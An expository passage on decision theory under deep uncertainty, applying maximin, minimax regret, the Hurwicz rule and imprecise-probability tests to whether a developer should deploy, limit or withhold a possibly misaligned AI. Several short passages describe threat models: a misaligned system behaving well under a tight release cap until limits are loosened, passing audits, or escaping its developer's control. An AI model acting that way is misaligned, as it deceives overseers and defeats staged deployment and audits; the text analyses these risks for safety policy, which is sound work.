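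With several subgroups, the designer relies less on the AI in stages as α rises. Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which 65% of one subgroup and 52% of another need treatment, while the share in every other subgroup is outside the middle third. By their formulas, the designer starts hedging in the 65% subgroup when α reaches 12.5%, and in the 52% subgroup at about 48%. The designer gives up more by hedging in the second subgroup because hedging there lets the AI influence the treatment of only 4% of patients, compared with 30% in the first. When α reaches 50%, the designer stops using the AI in all subgroups.

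The worst case combines a hostile AI with unfavourable facts, and an appendix treats the two separately. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, a hostile AI can do no damage if the facts are favourable, because it could only get patients treated who need it. An aligned AI brings no gain if the attributes are useless. The designer should therefore rely on the AI if the weight on a hostile AI and the weight on unfavourable facts add up to less than one, so a designer who is fairly confident that the facts are favourable can accept a lot of doubt about the AI.

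### Capping the numbers and restricting the inputs

In a June 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe*, the designer fixes the share of each group to be treated, and the AI chooses the individuals. Hospitals can easily count the people they treat, even when they can't tell whether each decision was right. The designer can also restrict how informative the AI's inputs are. The hedge points disappear because a misaligned AI can no longer get a larger category treated than the designer intended.

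In one example, treatment would help 4/9 of a group and α is 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, no treatment rate makes the AI worth using. Suppose the designer treats a sixth of the group and chooses inputs so coarse that at least a third of the patients in any category would benefit. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, for a weighted average of 1/36. Using the AI is slightly better than treating nobody, because even the worst-chosen patients have a one-in-three chance of benefiting.

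These restrictions work best where the success rate is close to one half. If treatment helps only 10% of a group, no restriction can guarantee that badly chosen patients have more than a 10% chance of benefiting. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups with success rates of 10% (over 75), 70% (40 to 75) and 4/9 (18 to 39). As α rises, the designer stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last. Working through the model gives cutoffs of about 56%, 71% and 90%, from oldest to youngest. This ordering makes sense because the designer already has a good idea of what to do for the oldest patients, so the AI is least needed for them.

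### Limited deployment as a cap on exposure

The most useful idea for AI deployment is that a cap on what an AI can affect can limit the damage, whatever the AI's goals are. This limit doesn't depend on an audit, so it holds even if misaligned systems pass every test. It suits narrow uses in which each mistake hurts one person, such as approving loans or insurance claims.

However, a cap doesn't automatically improve the trade-off. Suppose the developer released the full model to 10% of users, and gains and losses both shrank in proportion, to 10 and −100. The Hurwicz score would be a tenth of the score for full deployment. Full deployment is better if that score is positive, and withholding is better if it is negative, so partial release is never the single best choice under this rule, though minimax regret can favour it. A cap is worth having when it reduces the worst case by a larger proportion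 than the best case. The hedge point keeps half of the trust point's best case and a third of its worst. Limited deployment in the payoff table keeps 30% of the gain and only 8% of the loss, because it restricts tools, adds monitoring and reduces the number of users.

The hospital's AI can't hurt a patient whose treatment it doesn't influence, but the harm from a general AI system may not depend much on the number of users. A model that could escape its developer's control, or help one user build a weapon, might do almost as much damage after a small release as after a large one. Suppose releasing it to 1% of users had a payoff of 1 if it was aligned and −900 if it was misaligned. This pilot would be better than withholding the model only if α was below 0.11%, compared with 9.1% for full deployment. The pilot would therefore be harder to justify than releasing the model to everyone, so the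 developer would have to limit what the system can do.

The hospital's AI also only makes recommendations or selects patients, and people carry out the treatment. An AI agent that runs code or moves money can cause harm directly. Developers can require human approval for some actions, but the model's guarantee also relies on reliable statistics about how often each decision is the right one. A hospital may know that 40% of patients need a treatment, but nobody has a comparable figure for the share of an AI researcher's code changes that are safe.

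Limiting the number of customers would also do little to lower the stakes of automated negotiations, which Herrmann and colleagues give as an example of what a more capable agent might do. The developer would need to separately limit the system's spending and the commitments it can make.

The payoffs differ too. In the hospital, a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, which is why the cutoff is often one half. If a mistake were ten times as harmful, as in the deployment table, the cutoff for the straight-line frontier would fall to 1/11.

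Fudenberg and Liang model a single decision and leave repeated interaction for future work. Companies usually start with a small release and expand it if nothing goes wrong. A misaligned system that understood this could behave well until the company loosened the limit, so a good record under a tight limit would be weak evidence that a looser one was safe.

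## Minimax regret and robust policies

Under maximin and the Hurwicz rule, a developer scores each option by its own outcomes. Minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage discussed in a 1951 paper, instead uses each option's regret, which is the gap between what the option yields in a state and what the best available option would have yielded in that state. The developer finds each option's largest regret across all states and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

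### The regret table

If the system is aligned, the best choice is full deployment, which yields 100. If it is misaligned, the best choice is withholding, which yields 0. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Limited deployment | 70 | 80 | 80 |
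| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The developer chooses limited deployment by a narrow margin. It would withhold if the restrictions leaked and limited deployment could lose more than 100. Here the loss under limited deployment is 8% of the full loss, so the choice changes once the full loss exceeds 1,250. For much larger catastrophes, minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as maximin, unless the table also includes a state in which withholding is disastrous.

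Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, the size of the possible gain affects the decision. If a successful full deployment were worth more than 1,030 instead of 100, the developer would deploy fully.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another reason for planners to judge options by regret rather than by worst outcome. Sometimes a disaster would be almost equally bad under every option. Suppose the table had a third state, in which a competitor's AI causes a loss of 4,999 under full deployment and 5,000 under any other option. Maximin would then require full deployment because of that difference of 1. The regrets in the third state are at most 1, so a developer using minimax regret would still choose limited deployment.

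Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, slightly lower than the 0.343 from choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost.

### The midpoint rule

A developer who trusts the range of priors can calculate regret from expected utilities. Suppose the only options are full deployment, with an expected utility of 100 − 1100p, where p is the probability of misalignment, and withholding, with an expected utility of zero. The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Above that threshold, the regret from deploying is 1100p − 100, which is largest at the top of the range. Below it, the regret from withholding is 100 − 1100p, which is largest at the bottom.

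Either way, the cost is 1,100 times the distance between p and the threshold. The developer should therefore deploy if the top of the range is closer to the threshold than the bottom is, which means that the midpoint of the range is below the threshold. (If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the choice is obvious.)

The economist Charles Manski derived this rule in 2018 for doctors who don't know how likely a patient is to be ill. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) sets out the derivation. The doctor can monitor the patient, which is best if nothing is wrong, or treat aggressively, which prevents the worst outcome but has side effects. Monitoring corresponds to deploying the AI, and aggressive treatment to withholding it.

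| Range of priors | Midpoint | Largest regret from deploying | Largest regret from withholding | Minimax regret | Maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.25 | 12.55% | 175 | 98.9 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.001 to 0.15 | 7.55% | 65 | 98.9 | Deploy | Withhold |

The rules disagree in the second row. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer considers only the 15% estimate, which gives deploying an expected utility of −65. Under minimax regret, the developer also considers the expected utility of 98.9 that it would give up by withholding if the sceptics were right.

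When the bottom of the range is close to zero, the developer deploys as long as the top is below about 18%, twice the threshold. A developer who knows nothing has a range from 0 to 100% and acts as if the probability of misalignment were 50%, as they would under the principle of insufficient reason. With two options, minimax regret in effect replaces the set of priors with its midpoint, and a critic could fairly ask what evidence supports the midpoint.

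If limited deployment is also an option and the range of misalignment probabilities starts at 0.1%, a developer using minimax regret deploys fully when the upper end of the range is below about 14%. Otherwise the developer chooses limited deployment, even if the upper end is 100%. This is an advantage over maxmin expected utility, under which adding one expert who said 30% would make the developer withhold the system.

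### Plans that use an audit

Regret can also help decide in advance how to respond to an audit. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that, when there are two possible actions, a plan's regret in each state is the probability that it leads to the worse action multiplied by the loss from that error. A conventional statistical test instead caps one error rate, usually at 5%, regardless of how much loss each type of error would cause.

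Suppose the developer deploys the system fully if it passes the audit and withholds it if it fails. If 95% of aligned systems pass, the regret for an aligned system is 5% of 100, or 5. If 5% of misaligned systems pass, the regret for a misaligned system is 5% of 1,000, or 50. The plan's largest regret is therefore 50, which is lower than the 80 for limited deployment without an audit.

If 90% of misaligned systems pass, the same plan has a largest regret of 900. The developer can reduce this to 72 by choosing limited deployment after a pass and withholding after a fail. Full deployment after a pass is the best plan only if fewer than about 7% of misaligned systems pass. This calculation requires the pass rate of misaligned systems but no prior probability of misalignment.

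### Options that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that removing an option the developer would never choose can change the decision. Suppose a regulator bans full deployment. The best possible result with an aligned system falls from 100 to 30, so the largest regret from withholding also falls from 100 to 30. Limited deployment still has a largest regret of 80, so the developer now withholds.

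If the regulator lifts the ban, the developer switches back to limited deployment. The ban would have stopped the limited release too, which a regulator might not have expected because the developer never intended to deploy fully. The developer doesn't switch if it applies the rule to priors from 0.001 to 0.25, because limited deployment is better than withholding at every prior in that range.

The switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the developer chooses the new option. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maxmin expected utility never has this problem, because adding or removing options leaves the order of the others unchanged. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* concludes that there are convincing arguments for rejecting minimax regret as a rule for choosing under ignorance.

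Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose option A yields 0, 1 and 3 in three states, B yields 3, 0 and 1, and C yields 1, 3 and 0. Under minimax regret, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

People could exploit the rule's dependence on the list of options. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding the right alternative. For example, a company that wanted full deployment could propose a reckless release that yields 1,100 if the system is aligned and −1,200 if it is misaligned. The largest regrets would then be 1,200 for the reckless release, 1,100 for withholding, 1,070 for limited deployment and 1,000 for full deployment, so full deployment would become the minimax regret choice.

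Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each state instead of the best one. In this example, the developer would then choose limited deployment despite the reckless proposal, but would still switch to withholding if the regulator banned full deployment. They also prove that when there are at least three options, any continuous rule based on ordinary regrets that satisfies independence is equivalent to expected utility with some set of probabilities for the scenarios. A developer who wants to use regret without probabilities therefore has to accept some dependence on the list of options.

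Defenders of minimax regret reply that consistency across different lists of options isn't valuable for its own sake. Dominitz and Manski say they want decision theory to improve the results of real decisions, and contrast this aim with axiomatic theory, which treats consistency across hypothetical choices as a virtue. Defenders can also point out that minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states that adding options that are never strictly the best in any state can't change the choice among the old ones. Adding full deployment can change the choice because it is the best option if the system is aligned, so it affects how much the developer gives up by withholding the system.

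This reply is reasonable for a developer with a fixed list of real options, but weaker for a regulator. Limited deployment and withholding would have the same effects on the public with or without the ban, so a regulator would find it hard to explain to the public why the ban should change which of them is better. A regulator using minimax regret would at least need to check that every listed option was feasible and that its payoffs were realistic.

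### Which scenarios to include

Planners often use minimax regret so that they don't have to defend probabilities. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners often have to defend a few extreme scenarios instead.

Anderson and Zachary's main example is the British electricity supply. In 2015, National Grid used five main scenarios and 14 variations to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts, and they found that the two most extreme variations alone gave the same figure. Changing the other 17 scenarios would have made no difference unless one of them became more extreme than those two. More generally, if a decision sets one quantity and the regrets are well behaved, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer. With n quantities, at most n + 1 are needed.

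Choosing among separate options can be just as sensitive. If the deployment table also included a more severe kind of misalignment, in which limited deployment loses 150, the developer would then withhold, however unlikely that kind was.

Anderson and Zachary suggest using a little information about probabilities. A planner might, for example, require each extreme scenario to be no more likely than the main scenario it came from. Another approach is to average the regrets. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures, mainly by their largest regret but also by their mean regret. The mean takes every model into account, but minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities for all 100.

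### Releasing the system to some users

So far, the developer has had to choose a single option for everyone. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes Manski's analysis of a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better and can give each to part of the population. A planner using maximin gives everyone the same treatment, but one using minimax regret divides the population to balance the risk of giving people the first treatment when the second is better against the risk of the reverse.

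Suppose the developer releases the full model to a share f of users, and gains and losses shrink in proportion. The regret is 100 × (1 − f) if the system is aligned and 1000 × f if it is misaligned. The largest regret is lowest, at about 91, when the two are equal. This happens when f is 1/11, which is also the threshold probability. If the loss were a million, the developer would release the model to only 0.01% of users. If the loss were still 1000 but the developer trusted a range of priors from 0.001 to 0.25, the share would be 36%.

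Releasing the model to 1/11 of users has a maximum regret of 91, only a little better than the 100 for withholding it from everyone. Limited deployment is better than both, with a maximum regret of 80.

Dividing the population makes sense in medicine because one patient's treatment usually has little effect on other patients. With an AI that could escape its developer's control, as in the earlier pilot example, even a small release might cause a loss of 900. If so, any release would have a regret of at least 900 if the system was misaligned, compared with at most 100 for withholding, so the release share that minimizes maximum regret would be zero.

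A lottery would avoid this problem in theory. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), minimax regret requires randomising when either of two choices might be better, and a version of the midpoint rule when randomising isn't possible. A developer could release the model to everyone with probability 1/11. The expected regret would be 91 in either state, even if the harm didn't depend on the number of users. But if the lottery selected release, everyone would face the full danger, and few governments would want to defend deciding that way.

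A regulator who used minimax regret would also need to decide whether to judge similar systems together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects has a regret of 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead, and 4 in the other if it doesn't. Considered separately, both projects should go ahead. Considered together, only one should, because the maximum regret is 6 for approving both, 8 for approving neither and 4 for approving one. A regulator could therefore approve two similar AI models if they applied at different times, but only one of them if their applications arrived together.

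### Partly possible states and unforeseen ones

In all these calculations, a state is either in the table or not. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state a degree of membership from 0 to 1, so that a developer can include a scenario without treating it as fully possible. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so the developer can raise one state's degree without lowering another's.

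To use degrees of membership with minimax regret, the developer multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership before finding each policy's largest regret. If alignment has a membership of 1, for example, the regrets in that state stay the same.

| Membership of misalignment | Deploy | Limited deployment | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 80 | 100 | Limited deployment |
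| 0.1 | 100 | 70 | 100 | Limited deployment |
| 0.05 | 50 | 70 | 100 | Deploy |

Dominitz and Manski think a reasonable rule should have three properties. It should respect dominance, and it should ignore states with zero membership. And if a developer has chosen the best option for some state, raising that state's membership should not make the developer switch to an option that is worse in that state.

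Weighted minimax regret has all three properties, but weighted maximin can lack the last two. Suppose a cautious option pays 8 if the system is misaligned and 5 if it is aligned, while a bold option pays 6 and 9. With a membership of 0.5 for misalignment and 1 for alignment, the lowest weighted payoffs are 4 for the cautious option and 3 for the bold one, so the developer is cautious. If the membership of misalignment rises to 1, they become 5 and 6, and the developer is bold. Taking misalignment more seriously has made the developer less careful. (Dominitz and Manski's own example assumes negative payoffs, but the reversal happens only with positive ones.)

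Multiplying a state's payoff by a low membership can make the state look worse, because the zero point for payoffs is arbitrary. Regret avoids this problem because it is never negative, and zero always means that no other option would have been better. Reducing a state's membership therefore always makes that state matter less.

Degrees of membership may not settle the disagreement about misalignment, though. If the only options are full deployment and withholding, the developer deploys when misalignment's degree of membership is less than a tenth of alignment's. This is the same as maximising expected utility with the ratio of the memberships as the odds of misalignment. The sceptics and the concerned group could therefore have the same argument about membership that they had about probability. Dominitz and Manski say they don't yet know whether decision-makers will find the concept useful,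 and plan to study this.

Their treatment of unforeseen dangers is more original. They add a residual state for everything nobody has listed. The developer can't know the payoffs in that state, but may be able to bound how much better or worse one option could be than another.

Suppose alignment has a membership of 1 and misalignment 0.05, and the developer can only deploy fully or withhold. The largest weighted regrets are 50 for deploying and 100 for withholding, so the developer deploys. Suppose there is also a residual state with a membership of 0.03, in which deploying is never better than withholding and could be up to 5,000 worse. The largest weighted regret from deploying rises to 150, so the developer withholds. The developer would also withhold at any other membership above 0.02 for the residual state.

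This is a version of the precautionary principle. Dominitz and Manski build on work by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argued that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only known risks will make options that are open to surprises look better than they are. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If withholding could also be 5,000 worse than deploying, both options would have a largest weighted regret of 150, and the developer would have no reason to prefer either.

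Adding up weighted payoffs, as in expected utility, does not clearly favor either option, because deploying has an advantage of 50 in the listed states and the residual state could take away anything from 0 to 150. Minimax regret gives a definite answer because the developer considers only the worst end of the bounds. However, someone still has to justify the figures of 0.03 and 5,000, and it is not obvious what evidence could support them for a danger that nobody has described.

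### Options that are good enough

Another approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing.

The idea is common in robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed around 2000. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study of climate policy. The researchers modelled how people choose energy technologies and selected 1,611 combinations of uncertain assumptions to represent plausible futures. They compared the regret of a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology and a mix of the two. The mixed policy could do better than the tax alone under some conditions, such as when people had different preferences and new technologies became much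 more efficient as their use grew. Analysts who use robust decision-making also search for futures in which a promising policy fails, and use them to improve the policy.

In the deployment example, the developer could require a minimum expected utility and choose the option that meets it over the largest part of the range from 0.001 to 0.25.

| Minimum expected utility | Full deployment meets it up to | Limited deployment meets it up to | Withholding meets it | Choice |
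|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 25% (the whole range) | Over the whole range | Limited deployment or withholding |
| 10 | 8.2% | 18.2% | Never | Limited deployment |
| 40 | 5.5% | Never | Never | Deploy |

A developer that sets a higher minimum takes more risk. Once the minimum exceeds about 22, full deployment meets it over more of the range than limited deployment does. The decision therefore depends heavily on the minimum, and an ambitious company could justify full deployment by raising it.

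Mogensen and Thorstad worry that robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. To say that one option is acceptable over more of the range than another, the developer needs a way to measure parts of the range. The choice of measure makes no difference in the table, because each option's acceptable range starts at the bottom. But suppose one option is acceptable from 0.1% to 5% and another from 5% to 25%. The first covers about 20% of the range on a linear scale, but about 71% if each order of magnitude counts equally. Choosing a scale looks much like assigning probabilities to the priors.

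Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. If none of the priors is correct, measuring the set doesn't amount to assigning probabilities, because there is no true prior for those probabilities to be about. They admit that researchers in this field often call probabilities unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. They also think the answer fails when the developer counts possible futures instead of priors, since exactly one future will happen. Even where their answer succeeds, the developer would have to choose between the two scales.

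Their positive argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. Suppose each prior in the set votes for the option with the highest expected utility. On an ordinary scale, full deployment gets 28% of the votes and limited deployment gets 72%. But if the developer listed three slightly different versions of limited deployment and they split its votes evenly, each would get 24% and full deployment would win. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so similar options don't take votes from one another.

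This works only if adding options doesn't change what counts as acceptable. Researchers who use robust decision-making usually define an acceptable result as one with low regret, so whether a result is acceptable depends on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe involves no regret but is still a catastrophe.

A fixed standard also avoids maximin's problem with disasters that hurt every option equally. If no option is acceptable in some future, that future doesn't favour any of them. But a developer using a fixed standard ignores how far an outcome falls below it. If anything worse than −50 is unacceptable, limited deployment at −80 counts as no better than full deployment at −1,000, which is a serious flaw when the risks are catastrophic. Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the matter, and point out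 that other voting methods might be better than approval voting.

### Robust decision-making in AI policy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar ideas to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend that the United States prepare with measures that would avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and that would leave the country's leaders as many long-term options as possible. This strategy is robust in the broad sense because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

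*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators, who face deep uncertainty, be able to act early and scale up their response, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work on robust decision-making. For policy in general, Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) argues for using several models and involving the public in the analysis, partly because this could help experts, officials and the public talk to one another again.

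Minimax regret can also be used to train AI. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to systems that learn a goal which fits their training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. The rule is to choose the behaviour with the lowest worst-case expected regret across all mixes of situations. One way to approximate this is to have an adversary search for situations in which the system falls furthest short of the best possible behaviour. Such training could make misalignment less likely, but a developer would still need a rule for deciding whether to deploy the system.

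A deployment study like the climate one would need a model of how release decisions lead to benefits and harm. The climate researchers could use data and theory to narrow the ranges for many of their assumptions, but for AI there is little evidence about how often misaligned systems pass audits or how much harm a small release could do. Running the model thousands of times could show which assumptions matter most, though it wouldn't provide that evidence. In the deployment example, one of those assumptions is whether limited deployment of a misaligned system would cause a loss of 80 or a loss of more than 100.

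## Rules that allow several acceptable choices

Maximin, maxmin expected utility, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret each select a single option (apart from ties), however little the developer knows. Other rules use the set of priors to sort the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. When the evidence is weak, several options may be acceptable, and the developer may pick any of them or look for a further reason to choose.

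### Imprecise probability as a view of belief

So far, the range from 0.001 to 0.25 has represented a disagreement among experts. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley thought that a set of probabilities can also describe the beliefs of one reasonable person. Walley held that someone with little evidence about a claim should have indeterminate beliefs about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished this indeterminacy from cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it.

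Walley explained such beliefs through betting. If a ticket pays $100 when the system is misaligned, someone with a single prior of 5% would buy it for less than $5 and sell it for more than $5. Someone whose priors range from 0.1% to 25% would buy it for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than $25, but might do neither at prices in between. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the same mathematics to regulation, which it compares to checking whether a financial position is acceptable under a set of stress-test scenarios.

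Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. A developer who was indifferent between full and limited deployment would choose limited deployment if its payoffs rose by 1. A developer with the whole set of priors would still be undecided, because full deployment would remain better at every prior below about 7%. *Should you go with your best guess?* also distinguishes indeterminate belief from distrust of exact numbers. A developer who thinks the chance of misalignment is about 5%, but wouldn't defend the exact figure, has not suspended judgement.

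Levi used the set of probabilities to represent inner conflict. He argued that someone torn between 0.001 and 0.25 should also include every weighted average of the two, because each is a possible resolution of the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his reasons for this step unclear.

A set of priors can be too wide to be useful. If the priors range from 0 to 1, they will still range from 0 to 1 after any ordinary audit result, so the developer never learns anything. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that slightly narrower sets can give reasonable results.

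### Three tests for an acceptable option

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares three tests:

- An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility for at least one prior in the set. Levi defended this test.
- An option is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected utility at every prior in the set. Walley used a version of this one.
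- An option passes interval dominance if no alternative's lowest expected utility is above the option's highest.

| Option | Expected utility over the set | Priors at which it is best | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −175 to 98.9 | Below 7.1% | Yes |
| Limited deployment | 2.5 to 29.9 | Above 7.1% | Yes |
| Withhold | 0 | None | No |

All three tests give this result. Withholding fails because limited deployment has a higher expected utility at every prior in the set. If the highest prior in the set rises above 27.3%, withholding becomes the best option at that prior, and all three options are acceptable. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would then have to withhold.

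The tests can also give different results. Suppose the priors run from 8% to 25%. Limited deployment is then better than full deployment at every prior, so full deployment is neither maximal nor E-admissible. But full deployment passes interval dominance, because its expected utility at the lowest prior is 12, which is above the 2.5 that limited deployment yields at the highest. This test compares one option at 8% with the other at 25%, although both involve the same system. Troffaes thinks interval dominance arguably keeps too many options, but it is quick to calculate and useful for a first cut.

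Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options. With more, an option can be maximal without being best at any prior. For example, the original set of options could also include a release to large businesses that yields 60 if the system is aligned and −500 if it is misaligned. Full deployment is better than this release at priors below 7.4%, and limited deployment is better at priors above 6.7%. Together these ranges cover every prior, so the business release is never the best option. It is still maximal because neither alternative beats it at every prior considered.

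Troffaes gives a reason to exclude such options. A developer could deploy fully with a probability of 44% and otherwise choose limited deployment. This lottery has an expected payoff of 60.8 if the system is aligned and about −485 if it is misaligned, which is better than the business release in both states. No lottery has a higher expected payoff than an E-admissible option at every prior.

Under any of the three tests, narrowing the set of probabilities can rule out acceptable options but never add one, so a good audit can help. If 5% of misaligned systems and 95% of aligned ones pass, a pass moves the set to between 0.005% and 1.7%, where full deployment is the only E-admissible option. A fail moves the set to between 1.9% and 86%, where all three options are acceptable. Full deployment remains acceptable because the sceptics' initial estimate was so low that even a failed audit leaves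 it under 7.1%.

### The charge that the tests exclude too little

Many people would expect a decision rule to advise against fully releasing a system that has just failed a good audit. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives a more general reason to worry that rules that allow several acceptable choices exclude very few options.

Mogensen compares two charities. Make-A-Wish Foundation grants "wish experiences" to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that spending between $757 and $3,197 on bed nets does as much good as saving a young child's life. For someone who only wants to do the most good, Against Malaria Foundation looks like the clear choice.

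However, donations have indirect effects. Saving children might increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and over the long run these effects could matter far more than the lives saved directly. Mogensen argues that the evidence about them is too weak to justify precise probabilities, so a reasonable set of probability assignments will include at least one under which Make-A-Wish does more good. Neither charity is then better under every assignment in the set, so under maximality the donor may give to either.

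E-admissibility might do better here by ruling out a donation to Make-A-Wish. If bed nets were harmful because they increased the population, a donation to family planning would probably do more good than one to Make-A-Wish. If some such alternative is better than Make-A-Wish in every scenario where bed nets do harm, Make-A-Wish is never the best option, so it isn't E-admissible. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist.

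Mogensen is also sceptical that a donor who follows maximality would have to support work on the long-term future, such as raising awareness of dangers from AI, because there is little evidence that this work succeeds. A similar problem affects the deployment example. Suppose the developer can't rule out that releasing any version of the model has long-run side effects with an expected value of −3. At a prior of 25%, limited deployment would then be worse than withholding, so withholding would become acceptable. If the side effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, calculations based on the payoff table would not rule out any option.

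Mogensen admits there is no proof that the set must be so wide and appeals to intuition instead. Mogensen also doesn't insist that maximality is correct. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. The argument applies to someone trying to weigh every consequence for everyone, however far in the future. A regulator with a narrower legal duty, such as preventing deaths and major damage, could leave out many of the remote effects.

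*A note against the maximality rule* objects to maximality with an AI policy example in which a pause in AI development has a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 of lowering existential risk. If pausing could do as much harm as good, pausing would be better at some probabilities in that range and not pausing would be better at others, so maximality would permit both. A comment on the essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* adds that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. Whether an option is acceptable can therefore depend on an arbitrary decision about which probabilities to include.

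In the deployment example, the tests rule out withholding the model but leave open the choice between full and limited deployment, on which a company and its regulator are most likely to disagree. The tests also create an incentive to find sceptics. Under E-admissibility, a company that wanted to release its model fully would need to include only one expert whose estimate is below 7.1%.

Some AI researchers now build sets of probabilities into AI systems. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a language model that uses interval dominance to rule out answers and commits to one only if it is the only one that remains. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), AI agents compare plans by their lowest expected results. These sets represent an AI's uncertainty about answers or its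 surroundings, rather than people's uncertainty about the AI. A developer left with several acceptable choices also can't avoid choosing as the language model can, because doing nothing means withholding the system.

### Keeping the status quo

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposed an inertia assumption for people with incomplete preferences. They keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. In the deployment example, preferring an alternative means that it has a higher expected utility than the status quo at every prior in the set.

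The developer's choice depends on the status quo, even when the numbers are the same. If the status quo is withholding, the developer moves to limited deployment, which is better at every prior, but not to full deployment, which is worse than limited deployment at priors above 7.1%. If the system is already fully deployed, the developer leaves it in place, because neither limited deployment nor withholding is better at every prior.

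| Status quo | Choice if the top of the set is 25% | Choice if the top is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Limited deployment | Withhold |
| Limited deployment | Limited deployment | Limited deployment |
| Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

People can disagree about what the status quo is. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, define it as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. For a company that releases every model it finishes, doing nothing means leaving the new model on the server, while keeping its previous decision means releasing it.

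The dispute gets harder when other companies are deploying similar systems. A cautious regulator could say that the status quo is a world without this model, so the developer has to show that releasing it would be better. The developer could reply that the world is already changing and that holding back would depart from normal industry practice. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing in the payoff table favours either. In practice, the law often sets the default, which is withholding if the developer needs approval before release and deployment if a regulator has to order a recall.

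Inertia also needs a better justification than habit. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. A good reason to favour withholding a model would be that the developer can release it later but may not be able to undo a release. This reason would apply even if withholding were not the status quo.

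### Choosing among the acceptable options by the worst case

The developer can also narrow the list by applying a second rule to it. Stewart discusses a two-step rule that Levi and others have studied. The developer first discards every option that isn't E-admissible, then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. In the deployment example, the developer chooses limited deployment.

A developer who used maxmin expected utility alone would make the same choice. No option in this table does better when misalignment is more likely, so every option's worst case is at the highest probability of misalignment in the set. The option with the best worst case is therefore the best option at that probability, which makes it E-admissible, so the first step never changes the result.

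The first step of the two-step rule can change the choice when an option pays the same in every state. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, a third pays 4 only on heads, and a fourth pays 4 only on tails. The sure 2.35 has the best worst case, but at each probability in the range, at least one other option has a higher expected value. Under the two-step rule, the chooser therefore discards the sure 2.35 and takes the option paying 3 or 2, whose lowest expected value is 2.28.

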